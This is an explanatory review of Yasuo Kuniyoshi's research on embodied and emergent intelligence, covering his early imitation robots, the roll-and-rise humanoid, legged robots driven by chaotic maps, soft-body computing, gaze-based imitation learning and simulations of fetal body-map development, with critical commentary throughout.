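# Yasuo Kuniyoshi's research on embodied and emergent intelligence

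## Kuniyoshi's thesis and its relation to Brooks and Pfeifer

Yasuo Kuniyoshi is a Japanese roboticist at the University of Tokyo who builds robots and computer simulations to study how intelligent behaviour arises in humans. He heads the university's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, and his ISI Laboratory has announced his appointment as programme director for Goal 3 of Japan's Moonshot research programme. Goal 3 is to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves and live alongside people. Kuniyoshi's thesis is that intelligence emerges from the interaction of a body, a brain and an environment. Behaviour is emergent in this sense if it is organised but nobody programmed or trained any part of the system to produce it.

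Kuniyoshi argues against a long-standing way of building robots, in which one module turns camera images into a description of the scene, another plans from that description, and a third converts the plan into motor commands. The modules exchange symbols, such as "block A is on block B", and the designer decides beforehand which symbols exist and what each one means. Kuniyoshi used this approach in his own early robots.

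### Learning by Watching

Kuniyoshi received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1991 and then joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government institute, according to the biography in his conference abstract *A Constructive Study of Emergence and Development of Embodied Cognition* (2019). In those years he studied how a robot could learn an assembly task by watching a person do it. Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba (1991, in Japanese) described a system that used stereo video cameras and treated each action as a partial change in the state of the scene over a period of time. It divided the continuous performance into actions wherever certain visual features changed, gave each action a symbolic description, and translated the descriptions into commands for a robot arm.

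*Qualitative Recognition of Ongoing Human Action Sequences* (Kuniyoshi and Inoue, 1993), presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, describes the recognition part of the system, which followed block assembly in real time by controlling where and when it directed its attention. *Learning by watching* (Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue, 1994) describes the full system, which also analysed the dependencies between operations and built a hierarchical task plan. The robot could carry out this plan in another workspace, with the blocks in a different starting arrangement, and reach an equivalent goal.

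The system relied on symbols throughout, and its makers called it "model based and integrated at the symbolic level". The symbols probably explain its best result. A robot that only copied the path of the human hand would have failed when the blocks were in different positions, whereas a plan that describes the blocks and their relations would still work. But the engineers had to define in advance what counted as an action and which visual change marked its beginning, and they could list these completely because the robot only had to deal with blocks on a table.

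### Why separate modules fail outside the laboratory

*Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development* (Kuniyoshi, 2019) starts from the argument that independent units for recognition, action, decision-making and language will not combine into a system that copes with a wide range of real situations, because the same internal symbol can mean different things to different units as circumstances vary. Suppose a vision module outputs "cup" whenever it detects a certain shape, and a grasping module handles anything labelled "cup" as a rigid object. A soft paper cup full of hot tea has the right shape but isn't rigid, and nothing in the message between the modules shows the mismatch. The designer can add a symbol for soft cups, but the next exception will need another.

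The underlying issue is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. It is the problem of how symbols inside a system come to be correctly connected to things in the world. In Learning by Watching, the engineers made the connections themselves by writing detectors for the visual changes that mattered. It is harder to build a system that makes its own connections and keeps them correct in situations its builders never considered.

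Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticized the modular design in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), and Kuniyoshi adopts his criticism. Brooks had already proposed a remedy in 1986, a controller built from layers that run in parallel, each with its own route from sensors to motors. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. No layer maintains a model of the world for the others to use. On Kuniyoshi's reading, the shared body integrates the layers. When one layer turns the robot left, the sensors of every other layer turn too, which changes their readings and therefore the layers' outputs. This physical coupling keeps the layers consistent without any translation between them.

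That account slightly overstates the body's role in Brooks's designs, since Brooks also wired his layers so that one could suppress another. Kuniyoshi's later robots, which use chaotic maps to drive the motors, come closer to coordination through the body alone. In their basic version, the motor units have no signal connections between them and influence one another only because they move and sense the same body.

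### What he means by embodiment

Kuniyoshi builds on this point about the shared body to define embodiment as the lasting constraints that a body and its surroundings place on everything an agent does and senses. These constraints don't dictate any single action. In his example, a swinging arm can follow infinitely many paths, but the distances between its joints stay the same on all of them.

A line of geometry makes the example exact. Let s be the position of the shoulder, e the position of the elbow and L the length of the upper arm. Then at every moment

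|e − s| = L.

Because L never changes, differentiating with respect to time gives

(e − s) · (ė − ṡ) = 0,

where the dots over the letters mark velocities. Relative to the shoulder, the elbow can move only at right angles to the upper arm. So the constraint applies to velocities as well as positions, and Kuniyoshi's definition explicitly covers both. Neither equation says which way to swing, how fast, or whether to swing at all. He calls such constraints "orthogonal" to the interaction for this reason.

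He sees two advantages in the definition. First, the arm's geometry holds in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas a neural network trained on labelled examples depends on particular pairs of input and output and may fail on unfamiliar input. Second, if a robot's body resembles a human one, its behaviour will obey some of the constraints that people know from their own movements, so they should be able to make sense of it, much as they make sense of a dog's.

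The first advantage is smaller than it sounds. Constraints narrow the range of possible behaviour, but some process still has to find the useful behaviour within that range. For example, the distances between a person's joints stay constant even when the person is falling downstairs.

Sometimes physics alone is enough to produce walking. The passive dynamic walker, which Tad McGeer described in 1990, is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no motor and no computer. Gravity supplies the energy, and the builder chooses the centre of mass, the length of the limbs and the shape of the feet so that each step leads into the next. *On the Information Theoretic Implications of Embodiment* (Pfeifer, Lungarella and colleagues, 2007), which Kuniyoshi co-wrote, reports that when engineers add motors at the hips or ankles, the machine can learn to walk on level ground in a fairly short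 time, using the cycle its legs already follow as the target for learning.

The walker and the swinging arm illustrate different things, though writers on embodiment often treat them as the same. The arm's geometry rules out some movements but doesn't select one. On a suitable slope, the walker's dynamics settle into one gait, and its legs can do little else. Most bodies fall somewhere between the two. Pfeifer and colleagues give the example of a loosely hanging arm, which bounces along a complicated path with hardly any control, although guiding the same hand in a straight line takes a great deal. A controller can take advantage of the movements that the body makes easy to control.

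### Pfeifer and the measurement of structure

Rolf Pfeifer, who worked at the University of Zurich, is the theorist whose ideas are closest to Kuniyoshi's. Brooks had shown that a robot could do without a central model. Pfeifer asked what a body contributes in its place, and his answer concerns sensing as much as movement. A robot changes its sensory input by acting, and if its movements respond to what it senses, the input becomes more regular and therefore easier to learn from. When a hand picks something up, for example, touch and sight vary together, because the fingertips are dense with touch sensors and the arm tends to bring objects towards the middle of the visual field.

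The 2007 paper backs this with a measurement on a robot whose camera tracked whatever stood out in the scene. In one condition the camera's movements depended on what it saw. In the other the experimenters broke that link. The analysis used two quantities across the visual field: entropy, which measures how unpredictable a signal is, and mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another. With the link intact, entropy fell significantly at the centre of the image and mutual information rose. With the link broken there was little change in either. (The paper is a review, and the data come from an earlier experiment.)

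Some of this follows directly from the set-up, since a camera that keeps its target in the middle of the frame will record similar values there. Still, the regularity came from behaviour, before any internal processing, and learning requires regularity of that sort. Pfeifer and Christian Scheier had found something similar with mobile robots, which could reliably tell large wooden cylinders from small ones only when they coordinated movement with sensing. Lungarella and Sporns (2006) report in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* that movement and body shape can induce such regularities within the neural controller as well as in its input.

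The camera experiment isolates the sensorimotor loop, the cycle in which movement changes what is sensed, which in turn changes the next movement. Because a simulated camera in a simulated room would also have such a loop, the result is stronger evidence that an agent should act on its surroundings than that it needs a physical body. Pfeifer and colleagues expect similar effects in brain areas far removed from the senses, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

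Seventeen years later Kuniyoshi returned to the subject with two colleagues. Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Informational Embodiment*, treat the body as a communication channel in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory, with a capacity that depends on the number, placement and precision of its sensors and motors. Their basic relation is

log R_X = k log R_Y,

where R_X is the number of positions of one precise device, R_Y the number of positions of a crude one, and k the number of crude devices that match it. A motor with 1,024 positions is worth ten on-off switches, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Five joints with four positions each give the same total. Precision grows exponentially while the number of parts grows only linearly, which suggests to the authors how animals get accurate movement out of imprecise muscles.

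The same counting applies to contact with objects. A hand with three fingers, each able to take three positions, has 27 configurations when it is empty. Once the fingers hold an object, they have to move together, and Pitti and colleagues count only three configurations. This reduces the information the controller has to specify by about 3.2 bits. A full grip on a rigid object leaves one configuration and an entropy of zero.

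Roboticists know that manipulating objects is harder than waving an empty hand, though this argument implies it should be easier. Pitti and colleagues admit the paradox and reply that the constraints are difficult to identify. This considerably weakens their argument, since identifying the constraints is most of the engineering problem. The equivalence between motors is also idealised, because ten switches can replace one precise motor only if all 1,024 combinations put the limb in different and useful positions. These numbers come from worked examples on paper, not from a robot.

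Matej Hoffmann, a roboticist in Prague who has written with Pfeifer, objects to describing bodies as computing. In *The body is not there to compute*, a reply to the paper, Hoffmann (2025) argues that bodies act and that animals evolved nervous systems to do the computing. In his view, the passive walker does not compute, because nobody designed it to, unless one is willing to say that everything computes. Researchers have made springs and soft silicone arms perform calculations, but he regards these as demonstrations with little practical use. He also objects that a body pared down to an efficient code could turn out brittle, because efficient codes remove redundancy and animals owe much of their robustness to having many ways of making the same movement. To find a good controller, he would score performance on the task directly and search with reinforcement learning.

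Others keep the computational language. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), a theory of cognition on several timescales, places bodily processes in a "System 0" beneath fast and slow thinking and uses the passive walker as a standard example of "morphological computation". Hoffmann's objection to the word "computation" is the stronger argument, but it does little to weaken Kuniyoshi's 2019 definition, which is based on constraints and does not depend on the body calculating anything.

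### Why representations have to develop

Unlike Brooks, Kuniyoshi holds that thinking and communication "certainly" require internal representations. He thinks Brooks's 1986 design works for low-level behaviour like that of insects but is unlikely to scale up to thinking and communication. He offers no experiment to support his claim about representations. The claim is also awkward for him because representations bring back the grounding problem, which Brooks had avoided by doing without them.

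Kuniyoshi's solution is to have the system develop its own representations. If they form while it is already moving and sensing, they are connected to the world from the start, and no engineer has to connect them afterwards. He cites work by Luc Steels, Angelo Cangelosi and others in which shared signals or simple language emerged among interacting agents. The argument still has a gap, because a representation that was correct when it formed can become wrong when the body grows or the surroundings change, so the system must also keep correcting itself. This may be why he insists on continuous development, in which the same system acquires each new ability while it is running.

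This insistence also sets him somewhat apart from his own field. Developmental robotics has produced separate models of imitation, joint attention (two agents attending to the same thing) and word learning. Kuniyoshi warns that a collection of such models would have the same integration problem as the old modular robots, except that the parts to be integrated would be stages of childhood.

His picture of development comes from the psychologists Linda Smith and Esther Thelen, who describe it as change in a complex dynamical system, produced by many interactions in real time. As a first approximation Kuniyoshi treats the developing child as the solution of a fixed differential equation,

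dx/dt = F(x), with x(0) = x₀,

where x is the state of the whole system. Science knows neither the rule F nor the starting state x₀. Developmental psychologists observe the trajectory and try to infer the rule. Kuniyoshi wants to run candidate rules as well and see where they lead, and he calls this the constructive approach. The researcher hypothesises a minimal set of generating principles, builds them into a body in an environment, lets the interactions unfold, compares the result with human development, revises the principles and begins again.

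The equation is also why he starts before birth. In a nonlinear system, small errors can grow until the simulated trajectory no longer resembles the real one, so the earliest period is the safest to model. The womb is also a simpler environment than the world outside. This reasoning led him to simulate a fetus.

Minoru Asada's cognitive developmental robotics uses much the same cycle. JST's *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach* describes how researchers form a hypothesis from existing disciplines, simulate what real robots cannot easily do, such as bodily growth, test the outcome on humans, animals or robots, and then repeat the process. The two programmes also share researchers, since Exaly's *yasuo kuniyoshi publication by citations* (2024) includes the 2001 and 2009 papers that set out and surveyed Asada's approach. Asada's project ranges from body movement to verbal imitation and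 empathy, with a separate model for many of the steps, while Kuniyoshi places more emphasis on growing everything from one starting point.

A sceptic about embodied cognition in general can accept most of this without changing their mind. Every mind that psychologists have studied had a body, so the claim that bodies influence minds rules out almost nothing. Much of what cognitive scientists try to explain, such as grammar, arithmetic or memory for lists of words, also has no obvious connection with bodily features such as arm length.

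Robot experiments are the best answer to the charge of vagueness. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, argue that robots, together with information theory and a developmental perspective, let researchers investigate questions that are hard to study by other methods. An experimenter can change a robot's body without changing its controller, or the controller without the body, and record every signal that passes through the robot. "The body matters" then becomes a falsifiable claim about how much a given change to the body alters a given measurement. The charge about grammar and arithmetic is harder to answer. The robot results above concern walking, looking and telling cylinders apart. Kuniyoshi's account of how thought could arise from such abilities depends on a single system that keeps developing, which he presents as a research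 programme.

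## Robots whose behaviour comes from the body

### Getting up from the floor

In the early 2000s Kuniyoshi and his colleagues built an adult-sized humanoid to find out how much of a difficult movement a body can do by itself. In a movement they called "roll-and-rise", the robot lies on its back, swings both legs up and uses the momentum of the downswing to roll onto its feet. Terada, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2003), in *Analysis and control of whole body dynamic humanoid motion*, contrast this with the stable walking that was then standard for humanoids. Roll-and-rise links several movements that never settle into a stable state. It is also hard to calculate in advance, because different parts of the back keep touching the floor and each contact adds friction and a reaction force.

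People learn the movement without solving equations, so the group began by recording them. For *Global Dynamics*, Yamamoto and Kuniyoshi asked subjects to rise from their backs by swinging up their legs, without twisting or using their hands. They then overlaid plots of hip angle against knee angle from 11 trials by one subject. The curves spread out while the legs were swinging and came together near the end, when the subject's centre of gravity was above the feet. In a project report for fiscal 2003, Kuniyoshi and colleagues also describe convergence around the time the person's weight passes from the hips to the feet.

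People may converge on a posture merely out of habit, so the group analysed a mechanical model of the movement to check whether the moment of convergence matters. In the model, the attempt fails unless the body meets a strict condition at the moment of weight transfer, though the path and timing of the legs can vary within a certain range just beforehand. The University of Tokyo's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind* calls the moment of transfer a "very narrow gateway". Speed matters at that moment as well as posture. When Yamamoto and Kuniyoshi had the subject land with the feet 30 cm further out, the joint angles looked much the same as before, but the speed of the head differed.

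Kuniyoshi and colleagues compare the body to a ball in a hilly landscape. While the legs swing down, the ball rolls down the side of a valley, and a small push hardly changes where it ends up. At the moment of weight transfer, the ball is on a ridge, where a small push decides which way it falls, so a controller should concentrate its effort there. Posture also changes the landscape. Lying flat corresponds to a deep, narrow pit, and raising the legs with a rounded back turns the pit into a wide, shallow valley.

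The robot they built on this principle was 150 cm tall, weighed 70 kg and had 46 degrees of freedom. It went from lying flat to a crouch within two seconds, according to Kuniyoshi, Ohmura and colleagues (2005), in *Dynamic Roll-and-Rise Motion by an Adult-Size Humanoid Robot*. Kuniyoshi adds in his lecture slides that a balance controller using a gyroscope switched on the instant the feet landed.

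The project ran hundreds of trials on the real robot, many of which failed, and the failures are informative. Neither the total energy used nor the total deviation of the joints from their intended paths separated successes from failures. The timing of the energy did. The measure was the "centre of gravity" in time of the energy that all the motors put in, which one can write as

t̄ = ∫ t P(t) dt / ∫ P(t) dt,

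where P(t) is the motors' combined power at time t. A robot that delivers 400 joules at 0.4 seconds and another 400 at 0.8 has a t̄ of 0.6 seconds. If it delivers 600 at the earlier time and 200 at the later one, the total is the same but t̄ falls to 0.5.

This is good evidence that timing decides the outcome, but weaker evidence that control matters little during the rest of the movement, because the motors were running then too. Pushing the robot at different moments and comparing how often it still got up would test the second point more directly.

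The group also asked whether people watching the movement attend to the same moment. Thirty people watched 64 clips of two performers, cut off at eight different points, and guessed whether each attempt would succeed. Kuniyoshi and colleagues report that the observers gained much of their information near the gateway. Kuniyoshi takes this as a sign that people with similar bodies share a "knack" for doing an action and a "focus" for watching it, which would help them imitate each other. A simpler explanation is that the outcome becomes visible when the body's movement determines it, and an observer with a quite different body could also learn to watch that moment.

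Kuniyoshi's project described the result as a world first. That is true only of the dynamic version, since AIST (2002), a Japanese national research institute, had already announced a 154 cm humanoid that could get up from its front or its back. His team also drew the broader conclusion that human behaviour owes more to the constraints of body and environment than to regulation by the central nervous system. The timing result suggests that the body determines most of the path and the controller has to act at the right moment, which doesn't support so strong a claim.

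In the original work, the engineers found that moment for the robot. Kuniyoshi (2005), in *Knacks and Focuses of Whole Body Movement*, reports a later method that finds control points automatically by working out which states the body can still reach, though the group tested it only in simulation. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a controller that first learned in simulation how to get up at all, and then learned to follow the resulting motion under stricter limits. A real humanoid then got up from its front and its back on six kinds of terrain. The learned movement may still contain such a moment, but engineers no longer have to find it.

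### Chaotic maps coupled through the body

Roll-and-rise began with a movement that people had chosen, but Kuniyoshi and Suzuki (2004), in *Dynamic emergence and adaptation of behavior through embodiment as coupled chaotic field*, chose no movement in advance. They gave each motor unit in their simulated bodies its own chaotic map, a simple rule that produces bounded but irregular values when applied repeatedly to its own output. Two almost equal starting values soon lead to quite different sequences.

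Consider one leg of their insect-like robot. A sensor measures the angle of the leg, and the controller puts the reading x into the rule

f(x) = 1 − αx²,

where α is a constant that the experimenter sets. The result becomes a torque on the leg. The leg pushes against the trunk, and the trunk shifts the other legs, which hang on springs. At the next step every sensor reading therefore depends partly on what the other motors did, and the cycle starts again. In the basic version the body is the only link between the maps.

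The robot had 12 symmetrically arranged legs, each able to move in and out from the centre. It began with random movements and was travelling steadily within a few seconds, without reward or training. Tsukahara and Kuniyoshi (2008) then put a robot of this type in a square walled area. When it hit a wall, the regular timing between its legs became chaotic. After about 2.5 seconds the legs settled into a different pattern, and the robot moved off in a new direction.

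The robot searches because chaos keeps amplifying small differences between its legs, so it does not repeat one movement forever unless coupling holds the pattern in place. An example invented for this report shows this with two maps, both with α = 1.8, that start at 0.3 and 0.5. At each step, f gives each map an output from its current value, and the map's new value is 0.4 times that output plus 0.6 times the average of the two outputs. The last column shows the gap between the same two maps without coupling.

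| Step | Map A | Map B | Gap, coupled | Gap, uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.021 | 0.248 |
| 4 | −0.691 | −0.662 | 0.029 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.007 | 0.287 |

The shared average cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. If the two values are x and y, the coupled gap is therefore multiplied at each step by

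0.4 × 1.8 × |x + y| = 0.72 |x + y|.

Without coupling, the multiplier is 1.8 |x + y|, two and a half times as large. With coupling, the gap still grows occasionally, such as at step 4, but it shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.007 over the six steps. The two maps still jump between high and low values, but they now do so together.

In the robot the mixing is less even, because the body couples some legs more strongly than others and the coupling changes whenever a leg touches something. If all 12 symmetric legs pushed outwards equally at the same moment, their forces would cancel and the robot would not move. Locomotion therefore needs partial order, in which some legs move together and others lag behind. When the robot meets a wall, the forces on its legs change, so the old pattern cannot continue and the differences between the legs start to grow again.

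The robot shows that a body can quickly reorganise its movements after an event for which nobody wrote a rule, which is part of what Kuniyoshi wants from intelligence outside the laboratory. The robot has no goal of avoiding the wall, no preference for open space and no memory of the collision.

### How much the designer decides

Nobody programmed or trained the leg patterns, so they are emergent by Kuniyoshi's definition. He adds that any internal connections were symmetric and therefore couldn't specify a particular coordination. Calling the patterns emergent is still open to objection, because the designer's choice of body had already made locomotion likely. A robot with springy legs pointing outwards on all sides will travel somewhere if its pushes stay uneven for long enough. The design did leave open the direction of travel and the order in which the legs moved.

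Behaviour also depends on the settings. In *Quantification of Emergent Behaviors Induced by Feedback Resonance of Chaos*, Pitti, Lungarella and Kuniyoshi (2005) varied α in a simulated ring of ten masses joined by springs. Each map received a small input from a force sensor and sent a small signal to a motor. At α = 0 the ring did not move. It balanced up to about 0.097 and began to roll at 0.1. Between 0.15 and 0.4 it rocked, rolled, changed speed and, rarely, jumped. Its movements became more abrupt as α rose to 1.2, and beyond that it showed no organised movement.

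These numbers fit poorly with the idea that chaos in the maps drives the behaviour. An isolated map settles on a single value when α is below 0.75 and becomes chaotic only above about 1.4. The ring therefore started rolling at values of α where an isolated map would settle, and lost its coordination before an isolated map would become chaotic. The maps and body together may still behave chaotically, but resonance probably explains much of the rolling. Pitti and colleagues also give resonance a central role. They found a dominant vibration near 10 Hz, the ring's natural frequency, at which small pushes build up into large movements.

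The 12-legged robot may work differently, because its maps take their input mainly from sensor readings, whereas the ring's maps mostly take their own output as input. But in both cases the experimenter has to tune the system to a useful range. Pitti and colleagues chose the strength of the sensory feedback "empirically", so some of the search took place before the robot started moving.

Shim and Husbands (2012), in *Chaotic Exploration and Learning of Locomotion Behaviors*, also observe that coordinated patterns do not necessarily produce sustained locomotion unless the coupling strength suits the particular body and controller. Their simulated robots also start with oscillators that interact only through the body, but an added signal measures how well the robot moves forward. When performance is poor, the oscillators become more chaotic, which moves the robot on from useless patterns such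 as waggling or turning on the spot. The chaos decreases as performance improves, letting the pattern settle.

They also made the system automatically adjust the sensor signals to suit each oscillator, so that useful patterns last longer, and store a good pattern once it appears by strengthening direct connections between the oscillators. With these additions, the system learned to move a wide range of bodies and adapted again after damage. However, somebody now has to specify what counts as good movement, and the performance signal works much like a reward. Kuniyoshi and Suzuki had also proposed a way of adding goals without destroying emergence, so they evidently saw that undirected exploration was not enough.

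Kuniyoshi's basic model keeps the controller fixed, but Der and Martius (2015) proposed a new rule that changes the connections between sensors and motors while the robot moves. This rule, too, makes the robot's behaviour depend on its history. Kuniyoshi describes Der and Martius's aims as very similar to his own.

An experimenter could measure how much the behaviour depends on the designer by fixing the controller and all its settings, generating bodies at random, and counting how many start to travel. If most do, the principle is general, whereas success in only a few carefully shaped bodies would mean that the behaviour comes mostly from the designer's choices. Shim and Husbands come closest to this test with their variety of bodies, but their controller includes a performance signal, so their success is weaker evidence of what the body and the maps can achieve alone.

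### Soft bodies as computers

Coupling through the body implies that a body can carry information from one muscle to another. In *Towards Next-Generation AI That Truly Benefits People*, a set of Japanese lecture slides, Kuniyoshi presents a 2011 robot experiment in which Yamada and colleagues looked for this flow of information. A separate oscillator drove each muscle, and the oscillators interacted through the muscles and skeleton. The analysis used transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal helps predict the future of another, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. As coordinated behaviour appeared, a structured flow of information between the muscles appeared too. Transfer entropy can mislead when two signals share a hidden cause, and muscles on one moving skeleton share many such causes. Still, it provides a measure of coupling that other researchers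 can check.

Kohei Nakajima, a frequent co-author of Kuniyoshi's, has gone further and used soft bodies to perform calculations. The slides show a silicone arm, modelled on an octopus's, hanging in a tank of water. A motor moves the base of the arm in response to an input signal, and sensors along the arm record how it bends. The output is a weighted sum of the readings,

y(t) = w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + wₙsₙ(t),

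where each s is a sensor reading and each w a weight. Training changes only the weights. The arm supplies the rest, because its shape at any moment depends on recent inputs as well as the present one, and because it doesn't bend in simple proportion to the force on it. Engineers call this physical reservoir computing.

Hoffmann's doubts about the practical value of such demonstrations apply here, since a cheap chip can do the same calculations. The approach makes more sense when the robot needs the soft arm anyway. *Backpropagation through Soft Body* (Tomioka, Inoue, Kuniyoshi and Nakajima, 2025) treats the brain and the body as one system and examines how they divide the processing. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how much each adjustable number contributed to an error and changes it accordingly. Extending the calculation through a model of the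 body lets the same procedure tune the body's physical properties along with the controller.

This is relevant to the objection about the designer, because the computer can now choose the springs that an engineer used to choose by hand. It also moves the work away from the 2004 robots, which nobody trained to produce their behaviour. When an optimiser shapes a body for a task, the body still contributes to the behaviour, but the system has been trained to produce it.

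### Learning from human demonstrations and gaze

Kuniyoshi's laboratory also develops deep imitation learning, a method that relies on data. A person demonstrates a task, often by operating the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to produce similar actions from camera images. The laboratory's version also records where the person looks. The dblp bibliography of Kuniyoshi's publications lists seven papers published between 2020 and 2025 with "gaze" in their titles.

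Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2021) used gaze to teach a robot to thread a needle. The robot's neural network uses a coarse view of the scene to bring the thread near the needle, then a detailed view of the small area around the gaze point to thread it. Limiting the view to this area saves computation and prevents objects elsewhere on the table from affecting the robot's movements.

Peeling a banana takes longer, needs two arms, and involves an object that bends and tears. For this task the same three researchers divided the robot's actions into two kinds. Where the fingers need precision, the network reacts continually to the camera images. Elsewhere it plans a whole path at once, which keeps small errors from accumulating. As in roll-and-rise, close control is reserved for the places where it decides the outcome, but this time the robot learned the movements from people. Kuniyoshi's slide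 on the banana lists 180,000 training episodes, a figure that probably includes many other tasks.

Two 2025 papers led by Ryo Takizawa present methods meant to help robots learn more from each demonstration. One uses gaze shifts to divide a task into parts, on the reasoning that people look at the next object when they are about to start on it. Learning by Watching had divided tasks using visual changes that engineers specified. The other 2025 paper combines gaze with "bottlenecks" in the movement so that the robot can reuse its skills in new situations.

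This is not emergence in the sense that applies to the 12-legged robot, because the network learns from people demonstrating the task. Kuniyoshi's own criticism of trained networks therefore also applies to this robot. In his favour, the demonstrations come from a human body, and gaze is a bodily way of selecting information. Embodiment is thus a useful source of structure for learning, but his thesis gives it a larger role. His laboratory's need for so many demonstrations suggests that the body alone cannot generate skilled manipulation.

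The large robot models of 2026 rely on data even more heavily. Their developers typically train one network on demonstrations from many robots, as well as images and text, so that it can follow instructions in ordinary language. This challenges Kuniyoshi's view that abilities should develop continuously in a single body, because skills learned on one machine can help control another. The models still need data from bodies acting in the world. The 2025 work on gaze and bottlenecks would support Kuniyoshi more strongly if it let a robot learn a new task from far fewer demonstrations than a large model needs on the same hardware.

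## Simulating how a fetus and an infant learn about their own bodies

### Why the simulation begins in the womb

The robots driven by chaotic maps adapted to walls but did not learn. To study development, Kuniyoshi's group gave a similar controller to a simulated human fetus and added a model brain that learns from the sensations the fetus's movements produce.

Another of Kuniyoshi's reasons for starting before birth is that the connection between movement and touch is easier to learn in the womb. A limb moving through amniotic fluid meets continuous resistance, so movement and touch vary together from moment to moment, and a very simple learning rule can learn the connection. After birth, a limb moving through air feels almost nothing until it hits something. The brain then has to relate a sudden touch to a movement that began earlier, which is harder unless it has already learned the easier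 case.

Fetuses have plenty of opportunity to learn this way, since they start moving at around eight weeks. In *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, Fagard, Esseily and colleagues (2018) argue from observations and experiments on fetuses that this early movement lets a fetus feel its body and the consequences of moving it. They think the fetus can then start developing a body map, in which different places in the brain respond to different parts of the body. The best argument for a simulation is that it would be unethical to test this by preventing a human fetus from moving.

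### The model's body, spinal cord and cortex

In 2016, Yasunori Yamada, Kuniyoshi and colleagues published the current version of the model, which represents a fetus at 32 weeks of gestation. Its body has 21 rigid parts, 20 joints, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors, which are densest where human skin is most sensitive. The group based the body's proportions on scans of historical specimens and of a replica skeleton, and placed the body in an elastic sphere filled with simulated fluid.

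Each muscle has its own spinal oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls repeatedly. Sensors in the muscle send signals back to that oscillator. As in the basic version of the chaotic-map robots, the group deliberately left out any wiring between muscles. After an initial burst of random input, the simulated fetus kept moving without further prompting. The group compared these spontaneous movements, which no external stimulus or goal triggers, with published data on human fetuses. The simulated and human movements matched in several respects, including which body parts took part and how irregular the paths of the limbs were.

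Real spinal cords do connect muscles to one another, so the match shows only that much of the coordination could arise without such wiring. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* followed 18 infants from about four days old until they began to walk. It found that newborns move their legs using a small number of basic muscle coordination patterns, yet make the most variable movements. Those patterns could come from spinal wiring, the mechanics of the legs, or both, and Yamada's model can't be used to determine which.

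The cortex consists of 2.6 million spiking neurons, which send a brief pulse when their input pushes them past a threshold, and 5.3 billion connections. The long-range connections follow brain scans of 15 preterm infants. Connections between excitatory neurons change according to the timing of the spikes. If Δt is the number of milliseconds between the arrival of an input spike and the receiving neuron's own spike, the strength changes by

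+0.001 × e^(−Δt/20) when the input arrives first,

−0.0012 × e^(−Δt/20) when the neuron fires first.

A connection strengthens by about 0.00061 when its input arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens by about 0.00073 when the input arrives 10 milliseconds after. Because the weakening is slightly larger, connections between neurons that fire independently gradually fade. Connections last if their input regularly arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, so what the simulated cortex learns depends on regularities in the body and its surroundings.

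In the main experiments, the cortex receives sensations but does not control the muscles. Kuniyoshi justifies this by arguing that the nerve pathway from cortex to spinal cord is still immature at this age.

### Learning in fluid and on a flat surface

The group let identical copies of the fetus move either in the simulated uterus or on a flat, rigid surface, with five runs of 1,000 simulated seconds in each setting. They then froze the connections, stimulated different parts of the body and recorded which areas of the cortex responded.

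Both cortices had areas that responded to only one body part, but the cortex that learned in the uterus had significantly more of them, for the head, arms, trunk and legs alike. The group also fed both cortices recordings of proprioception, the sense of muscle length and tension, from whole-body movements. Of the areas that responded, 21.1% needed signals from several body parts at once after learning in the uterus, compared with 32.0% after learning on the surface.

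When an arm moves through fluid, pressure changes over the whole arm, so its touch sensors vary together. The fluid also lets one limb move without disturbing the rest of the body much. On a hard surface, a leg that pushes down changes the force on the back, which mixes signals from the two. Sensations in the uterus are therefore more correlated within a body part and, for proprioception, less correlated between parts. A rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire at nearly the same time will then tend to separate the parts.

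In a second experiment, the group transferred the trained cortices into identical newborn bodies, laid the bodies on the flat surface and moved an arm in front of their eyes. The cortex that had learned in the uterus had more areas that responded when sight and bodily sensation arrived together but not when either arrived alone. Neither cortex had any visual experience from the first stage, so the uterus-trained cortex's advantage must have come from what it had learned about the body. The group did not test whether the stronger responses to combined input would help a baby do anything, such as reach for an object.

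The flat surface only roughly represents preterm birth. Kuniyoshi calls it an "extreme version", and Hoshinori Kanazawa, the infant researcher who works with him on these models, notes in his Japanese lecture slides of December 2025 that shortened gestation is not the same as preterm birth. Preterm babies also have medical problems, and nurses often swaddle them or surround them with soft boundaries. The comparison also changes fluid, buoyancy and the surrounding wall at once. A run with fluid but no wall, or with a soft nest instead of a hard plane, would show which of them matters. The experiment is good evidence that surroundings can change what a simple learning rule extracts from the same body, but weak evidence about what goes wrong in preterm infants.

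The model cortex is also much simpler than a real one. It has no layers, no structural differences between areas, and no subcortical regions such as the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the real cortex. The basic result doesn't depend on these features, because it needs only correlated input and a learning rule sensitive to correlation. But the size of the effect is hard to extrapolate to humans, because a real thalamus could filter the signals before the cortex learns from them.

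### Whether body maps are innate

If primates are born with body maps, they might not need to learn them. Discover's *Innateness of Body Maps* describes a 2019 brain-imaging study in which Arcaro and colleagues stimulated the face, hands and feet of infant macaques, one only 11 days old. Each body part activated its own brain region, and the regions were arranged in a clear order in every animal.

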